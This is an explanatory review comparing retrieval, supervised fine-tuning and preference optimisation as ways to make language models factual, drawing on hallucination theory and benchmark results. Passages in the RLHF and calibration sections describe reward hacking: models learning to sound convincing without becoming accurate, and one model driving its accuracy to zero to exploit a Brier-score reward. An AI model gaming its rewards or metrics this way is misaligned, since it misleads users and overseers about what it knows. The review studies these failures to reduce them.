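# Training language models to be factual: retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation compared

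## What factual accuracy means and where training can change it

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, and in the process it stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It also produces fluent statements that are false or have no support, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

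Developers have five main ways to make a model more factual. They can give it relevant documents along with the question, or train it to imitate well-chosen example answers. They can also train it on people's choices between answers, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, or train it on grades it gives its own answers. Whether any of these helps depends on what caused the model's errors and on what counts as a correct answer.

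### True of the world, or true to the document

A model's statements are factual if they agree with the world, as far as evidence can settle the matter. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents given to the model, whether or not those documents are right. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark (a standard test set) for summaries, a passage claims that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the passage is faithful but false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites work that took the input text as the standard of "fact", which makes the two terms identical, but the survey follows Maynez and colleagues in distinguishing them.

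Some models do better on faithfulness and others on factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on long tasks to be answered only from a supplied document and on short questions to be answered from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% with the documents and 31% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and 57%. The tests differ in format and difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. But the two models swap order between the tests, which would be odd if factuality and faithfulness were a single skill. The distinction matters most for retrieval, where a model can go wrong either by overriding a correct document with what it recalls or by repeating an incorrect one.

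### What lies behind a false answer

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a minor composer may never have learned the right one, because the training text hardly mentioned it, or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it for this particular question. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that the second kind of error is common across models and datasets. In either case the model could have said that it did not know, so guessing is a separate fault. Even a model that knows little can avoid stating falsehoods if it answers only when it knows the answer.

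Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. To test storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article text, two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). A model passed the recall test only if most of its attempts at each question were right.

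Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly. Letting them reason in writing before they answered cut the failures to 11–12%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but when it answered directly, it recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. Small models had stored fewer facts. The one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-weight version had failed to store 23%.

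The gap between storage and recall is partly due to how they are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once on either of two heavily primed tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. When a model gets last week's news or a company's internal files wrong, it is more likely to lack the fact than to fail to recall it. Still, failed recall is clearly real. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model holds the right answer internally but would hardly ever produce it, even over many attempts. Supplying a missing fact takes more training text, a larger model, or a document provided with the question, whereas further training may improve recall of facts the model already stores.

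Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, also counts refusals over possible harm, but only refusals due to lack of knowledge bear on factuality. A model's knowledge is a poor guide to how readily it abstains. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 difficult questions from professional fields and instructed them to answer only when confident. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the best result, with 39% correct. Of the questions each did not get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% correct, but answered just 26% of the remainder wrongly. Some developers now measure knowledge and abstention separately. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic and English models, plots them on separate axes. Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to training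 and grading that reward a lucky guess but give no credit for admitting ignorance.

### How developers build a model, and where the five routes fit

Most developers keep the details of how they build a model private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process, including the data and intermediate versions. The process is fairly typical in outline. During pre-training, the first stage, the model works through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns only to predict the next one. Two shorter rounds follow, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as code and mathematics, and the other to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a pre-trained model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions dependably.

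Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. The main Olmo 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning, much of which rewarded results that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. About 47 days went on pre-training and the rounds between it and post-training, and 9 on post-training itself. Most of a model's knowledge is therefore in place before anyone begins to train it for factuality.

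Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. For factuality, the main decision is which answers to include, for instance whether to limit them to facts the model has already learned, or whether to include "I don't know" as an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model writes new answers as it changes (on-policy training), and each update pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

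Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked, and needs no separate reward model. As *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes, DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, using pairs that stay fixed during training (offline training). In that study, an automatic fact-checker, rather than people, marks the better answers. In self-rewarding schemes, the model produces its own training signal by judging its own answers. Tian and colleagues also tested a similar method, in which a model answers the question behind each claim 20 times and the share of the most common reply serves as the claim's truth score.

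Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) happens while someone is using the model. A search system fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model answers with them in its input. Basic retrieval changes no weights, so without the documents the model is exactly as accurate as before. In trained variants, developers also update the weights of the model or the search system to find and use documents better.

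### Scoring short answers

Scoring is easiest for questions with one indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 such questions in a benchmark, SimpleQA, and sorted the replies into three grades. If the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men, even with a hedge. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. A second language model grades each reply against the reference answer.

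These grades give two percentages. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Accuracy on attempted questions excludes abstentions, so a model can raise it by declining more questions. Cheng and colleagues, who use much the same grades, found that o3 got 57.0% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was more accurate on attempted questions, by 64.3% to 58.2%. Which model is more factual depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

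Training can produce the same shift with no gain in knowledge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied FLAME, a method that combines SFT and DPO, to a small model. The model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18% to 22%. It still answered about 3% of all questions correctly, and the share it declined rose from 81% to 85%.

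Wei and colleagues combine the two percentages in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. They acknowledge that this score can reward guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C / (N + A), so an extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 0.40, for example, a guess with a one in four chance of being right raises the expected score.

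A fixed penalty for wrong answers closes the loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right. Jackson and colleagues set p = 1 and put the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Even with this mild penalty, only three models in November 2025 scored above the zero that a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

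*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. It originally counted "No comment" as true, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. It therefore rated informativeness separately. Amatya and colleagues instead grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as SimpleQA does.

### Scoring long answers

A biography or an explanation contains dozens of statements, so a single grade for the whole is too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each answer into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. When people did the checking,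 ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, and automatic scoring is now the norm.

A later measure, SAFE, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number". The paper's measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction, and compares each claim with up to ten search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

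VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3% and left the rest undecided.

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports, also known as the detail level. Then:

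- Precision: P = S / T
- Recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims needed for a full recall score. Song and colleagues set it, for each kind of prompt, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. The score measures recall only loosely, because it isn't based on a list of what the answer should contain, and twenty trivial supported claims count as much as twenty important ones.

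If a biography makes 28 claims, of which 12 are supported, and K is 20, precision is 12/28, or 0.43, and recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1@K is then 2 × 0.43 × 0.60 / (0.43 + 0.60), or 0.50. The claim counts are roughly the averages that Amatya and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, before any factuality training. They report lower average scores (0.35, 0.47 and 0.37) because they score each biography separately and then average the results, so a surplus of supported claims in one biography does not make up for a shortage in another.

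Cutting the same biography to its five safest claims, four of them supported, raises precision to 0.80 but removes eight true facts. Recall falls to 0.20 and F1@K to 0.32. Min and colleagues warned that a model could raise its FActScore by writing less or abstaining more often, and this does happen. In the trials by Amatya and colleagues, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but it averaged 0.6 claims per answer and had the lowest F1@K of all the methods.

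F1@K has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a model for adding claims that are more likely to fail the check than to pass it. As long as S is below K, F1@K equals 2S / (T + K), which has the same form as the F-score for short answers, so the same algebra applies. In the 28-claim biography, an additional claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is better than one in four.

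## What theory predicts when a model does not know the answer

Scoring rules and training methods can both make guessing worth the risk. Two lines of theory predict which methods will produce models that guess when they do not know the answer. One concerns imitation and applies to supervised fine-tuning. The other attributes false statements first to the statistics of pre-training, then to the way developers grade their models.

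### Imitating someone who knows more or less

Suppose an expert writes example answers for fine-tuning, some of them about the birthplaces of minor composers. She knows 95% of the birthplaces and writes "I don't know" for the rest, while the model can correctly answer only 40% of these questions. Imitating her examples trains the model to answer about as often as she does, so it learns to name a town for about 95% of the questions, though it has no basis for its answer to at least 55% of them. If the percentages were reversed, the model would learn to decline about 60% of the questions, even though it could correctly answer most of those.

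Better imitation does not solve the problem. Let q be the question and h the fact the expert had in mind. The model cannot see h, so the best it can do is average over everything she might have known:

P(answer | q) = Σ P(h | q) × P(answer | q, h), summed over every possible h

Sampling an answer from this average is the same as picking one possible fact at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and then answering as the expert would if she knew it to be true. So the model picks a plausible town and states it as confidently as she would. The training loss falls as the model gets better at this, so developers get no warning. One model can also have both faults, if the expert knows more than the model does about music and less about chemistry.

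John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to make things up. As The Decoder reported, he compared the facts in a pre-trained model to a graph, and fine-tuning to learning what to do with that graph. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the model has already stored the answer, it learns to give answers it has stored. If another example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the film was not in the model's earlier training data, it learns to answer without having the fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested the argument in controlled fine-tuning experiments.

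The argument implies that no single set of examples suits every model, but it does not rule out supervised fine-tuning. Developers can test a model first and write "I don't know" only for the questions it gets wrong, though the resulting set fits only that model at that time. The mismatch may also be milder than in the composer example. Facts that are obscure to the expert are often obscure to the model too, so copying her could teach it to be careful in roughly the right places. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm the mismatch does.

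Schulman proposed combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Examples can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit an error, but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes. The model loses reward when it is overconfident and answers wrongly, and misses reward when it is too cautious, so reward is highest when its readiness to answer matches what it knows. Developers do not need to find out in advance what the model knows. Direct preference optimisation can provide part of this benefit if the model wrote both answers in each pair, though a fixed set of pairs reflects what the model knew when it wrote them.

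All this depends on a reward that tracks the truth. Schulman pointed out that the people who compare answers often lack the information to check them, and so tend to approve "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are harder to check because one error may sit among a hundred correct lines. A model trained on such judgements can learn to sound right without becoming more accurate. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

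### Why pre-training produces false statements

The imitation argument starts from a model that has already been pre-trained. Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training itself produces a model that states falsehoods, even if every document it learned from was true.

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that does badly on the test must also write many falsehoods:

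error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the test. The first is to give a falsehood a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes such a falsehood at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is to give a true statement a probability below the cutoff. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the cutoff. The true ones get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, which is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber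 truths, so nearly all of the 30%, twice the 15% on the test, must go to falsehoods.

Birthdays provide a check on the bound, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that doesn't know the date and never abstains gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid and gets half the test wrong. The bound then implies that its error rate when writing a date is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

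The result matters only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. The training loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling up all their probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to close such a gap. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

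The bound therefore applies to pre-trained models, not finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because its output doesn't resemble the text that a language model learns to match. Post-training has to move the model's output away from that text to eliminate the errors.

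### What the bound implies for rare facts

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), proved that a calibrated model must get a certain share of such facts wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the next item in a sample will be new, which is the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model states dates for those people as often as the text would, and nearly all the dates are wrong.

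*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". Such abstentions don't remove the problem, because the model learns to abstain as often as they appear in the text and still guesses the rest of the time.

In the proof, the unavoidable errors fall on facts missing from the training text. Facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and a model could memorise every one of them. The correction terms can also be large. With N training examples, the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once minus δ, 2/364 (for birthdays) and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For a calibrated model and a share of 20%, this lower bound is about 18% with 100 million examples, but less than 8% with one million.

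The 2024 framework also defined hallucination in a way that can include true statements. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by counting only false statements as errors.

Experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted pattern, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*. Models also rarely get national capitals wrong, which the training text mentions often. But the same paper points out that models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned several times, on publishers' sites, in CVs and in other people's reference lists.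 Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database, which fits the failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues found in frontier models. The bound therefore explains little of the error on well-documented facts.

### When answering pays

Whether an unsure model should answer or abstain depends on the scoring. Let a correct answer earn c points, a wrong one w and an abstention a, with c greater than w. If the chance of being right is q, then answering earns qc + (1 − q)w on average. That is more than a when

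q > (a − w)/(c − w)

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the threshold is (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores 0, the threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or one half.

The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three scores. If a correct answer earns 1 point, giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer sets the same 75% threshold as giving nothing for an abstention and deducting 3 points for a wrong answer. In a long answer, the same rule applies to each claim, and leaving a claim out counts as abstaining.

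OpenAI's published results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The table applies four scoring rules to these results, each giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. The last two columns are in points per 100 questions.

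| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −209.8 | −46.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −670.6 | −171.2 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, o4-mini scores higher. A penalty of a tenth of a point for each wrong answer is enough to reverse the order. The prompts did not mention a penalty, so the lower rows measure the models' default behaviour, not how well they can adapt to one.

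Ranking the outcomes does not settle the threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100%. Schulman raised a related problem with RLHF. The reward model learned from rankings, so it gave little indication of how much better one answer was than another. Such a model does assign scores, but the gap between two answers' scores mostly reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, so the gap will be wide if nearly everyone prefers a confident answer to an honest "I'm not sure", even slightly.

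### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading is the main reason models still guess after post-training. They examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains factual errors. They argue that the main benchmarks need to change because a few extra hallucination benchmarks can't outweigh them.

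*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple choice, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of scoring. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) extends the argument to agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. When a task lacks a necessary detail, guessing it usually scores at least as well as stopping to ask. The paper cites Kapoor and colleagues' finding that some graders of web agents give a zero both for abstaining and for leaking the user's card details.

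It is easy to prove that guessing maximises these scores, but much harder to show that the scores cause models to guess. Benchmarks influence which data, methods and versions developers keep, but they do not train the model themselves, and developers can accept a lower score. OpenAI released both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini while the same leaderboards were in use, and one declined about 24 times as many questions as the other. The pressure is probably real, but developers can evidently resist it. The argument is stronger when reinforcement learning itself rewards only correct answers, because the threshold of zero is then part of the training signal.

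As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be scored. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, stating the penalty in advance raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, without further training.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without stated scoring, this cut Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With stated scoring, it improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive because the model there picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

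### Whether a model can judge its own chances

The threshold rule is useful only if a model has some estimate of q. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot have one. In their view, its probabilities reflect how words occur together in text and carry no information about whether a statement is true. They also argue that it never really chooses between answering and abstaining, because it must always produce some continuation, and that changing its incentives cannot alter this. They conclude that only an outside checker can eliminate hallucination, and report that one they built prevented every false answer on their test sets.

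A language model can learn when to say "I don't know", because that is itself a continuation. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA also suggest that it has a useful estimate of its chance of being right. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it answered almost every question, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. That implies it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. If its decisions to decline had been unrelated to its chance of being right, its accuracy would have been about the same on both groups of questions.

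A useful estimate is not necessarily a good one. All four frontier models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough: at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so each would have done better to decline every question. Ackermann and Emanuilov are also right that incentives add no knowledge. Their outside checker works because it has facts the model lacks. That is a good reason to use a checker, but it is not evidence that training can't improve abstention.

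Other critics argue that any model must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic argument from the theory of computation. It lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The paper also points to questions that no program can always answer correctly, such as whether a given program will ever stop running.

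These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a model must state falsehoods. In the proof about programs that may never stop, the model can only answer yes or no, so it cannot abstain. Mohsin and colleagues do consider refusal, but count it as a different failing, incompleteness. The distinction matters a lot to someone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer.

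### What retrieval and training might change

Retrieval changes q, the chance that the model's answer is correct, but not the threshold for answering. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly from memory, and a good document raises that to 80%. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should now answer instead of abstaining, but with a penalty of 9 it should still abstain. Theory doesn't predict how much a document will raise the chance, or whether the model will detect that a document is unhelpful. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

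Training also may not produce the behaviour that a reward was meant to encourage. One approach has the model state its confidence with each answer and penalises it by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence loses 0.24 points per question on average, but it could avoid any loss by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

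A model can learn to exploit this loophole during training. In one set of runs in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the untrained model was right 9% of the time. Training on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy to zero, with a calibration error of only 0.05. A reward based on log loss, another standard measure of confidence, had the same effect. Two modified log-loss rewards raised accuracy to 18% and 20% and cut the calibration error from 0.51 to about 0.15.

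A reward built on the answer-or-abstain threshold has no such loophole, because a correct answer always scores higher than an abstention, but it can push a model to decline every question. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model that answers everything and is right 10% of the time averages −0.8 points per question. Declining every question raises its average to zero at once, while getting above zero requires it to work out which questions to answer. If it stops answering, on-policy training has no answers to score, so the model gets no signal about which ones would have been right.

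## Controlled experiments on supervised fine-tuning with known and unknown facts

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so everything depends on the example answers. Training raises the probability of each token of an answer, given the question and the tokens before it. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it minimises

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

Suppose a training example names the town where a composer was born, and the name is a single token. If the model already gives that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and the gradient on the token's logit is about ten times as large. The loss depends only on the token's probability, so the model can reduce it either by memorising this composer's birthplace or by becoming more likely to name a plausible town for anyone.

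"Curated data" can mean answers that are correct, answers whose facts the model already knows, or answers that admit uncertainty where the model is unsure. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that the first two properties matter. Fine-tuning the small model LLaMA-7B on true answers gave 28.8% accuracy, and shuffling the answers so that they were false cut this to 10.8%. In a separate test with only true facts, the model did best after training on facts it knew, worse after training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and worst after training on facts it did not know.

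### Varying the share of unknown facts

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pre-trained Google model, on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. The questions covered 12 types of fact from the database Wikidata, such as a person's birthplace or a region's capital. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so training could not supply the test answers.

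To find out what the model knew beforehand, they put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

- Highly known (24% of facts): the top answer is right every time.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer is right some of the time.
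- Weakly known (17%): the top answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

The capital of Toledo District in Belize was a maybe-known fact, because the model's top answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. The "unknown" label seems reliable, since even after fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

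Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained on each for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A straight line fits the results well:

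accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When half the training facts are known and half unknown, the line predicts that a model that has learned only the known half will score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the prediction by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, to 36.4%. In the actual run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end, so both predictions were too low but the predicted size of the fall was right. For a training set with no known facts, the line predicts 28.6% after full training, but the model scored 25.8%.

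The model learns unknown facts late, so the last term of the formula could reflect the effects of long training rather than of the unknown facts themselves. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples and trained on the rest. Training for fifty epochs then did little damage, so the unknown facts were the cause. At the best epoch, deleting them made almost no difference. Developers can therefore avoid most of the harm by either stopping early or filtering out unknown facts, though stopping early is harder when a model is learning many tasks that peak at different times. Scores also fell by up to 6 points on seven types of question that were absent from training, compared with up to 14 points on the trained types.

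Test accuracy is only a proxy for hallucination. It works here because the model trained on the half-and-half set answered every test question, so any drop in accuracy meant more false answers. But because that model never abstained, the experiment cannot show whether unknown examples make a model guess where it would otherwise have abstained. It measures how well the model can still use facts it already had.

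### Which known facts to train on

Training only on highly known facts did not give the best results. The table shows the test accuracy Gekhman and colleagues found after training on each category alone and on the natural mixture.

| Facts in the training set | All questions, best epoch | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
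| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on maybe-known facts raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 70%, compared with 60% after training on highly known ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on other categories. Presumably, examples the model already gets right every time give it little practice in recalling facts that it recalls unreliably. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had always answered correctly (last column).

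Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found similar benefits in two newer models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Training on maybe-known facts raised Qwen2's test accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0%. It also turned 3,618 weakly known or unknown facts into highly known ones, although none of them were in the training set. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on the untrained model, no facts changed in this way, so chance does not explain the result. A second round of training on the facts that were now maybe known, mixed with some highly known ones, added only 0.8 points for Qwen2 and 0.4 for LLaMA3.

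Fine-tuning on facts that appeared in pre-training can still harm factual accuracy if the model stored them poorly. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on true but little-known facts, and factual accuracy was 5–10% worse. Training on only the better-known examples worked as well as or better than training on the whole set. This is consistent with the result for maybe-known facts, since a model can know a fact fairly well without getting it right every time.

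### Replications on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because sorting the facts took over 15 million answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested only on highly known facts outside the training set. In the smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion weights), accuracy on these facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. With only known facts in training, it stayed near 96%. The 15-point fall is much larger than the 4-point fall in PaLM 2-S. PaLM 2-S could not answer about a third of its test questions even before the fall, but excluding them would raise its fall only to about 6 points. Differences between the models and the training settings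 may account for the rest of the gap.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people so that they could control what a model had seen. They first taught the model the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. When they replaced the fine-tuning questions for one attribute, such as university, with questions about people the model had never seen, accuracy on that attribute fell from 44–65% to 18–32%. Accuracy on questions about real-world facts fell from 20% to 14–18%.

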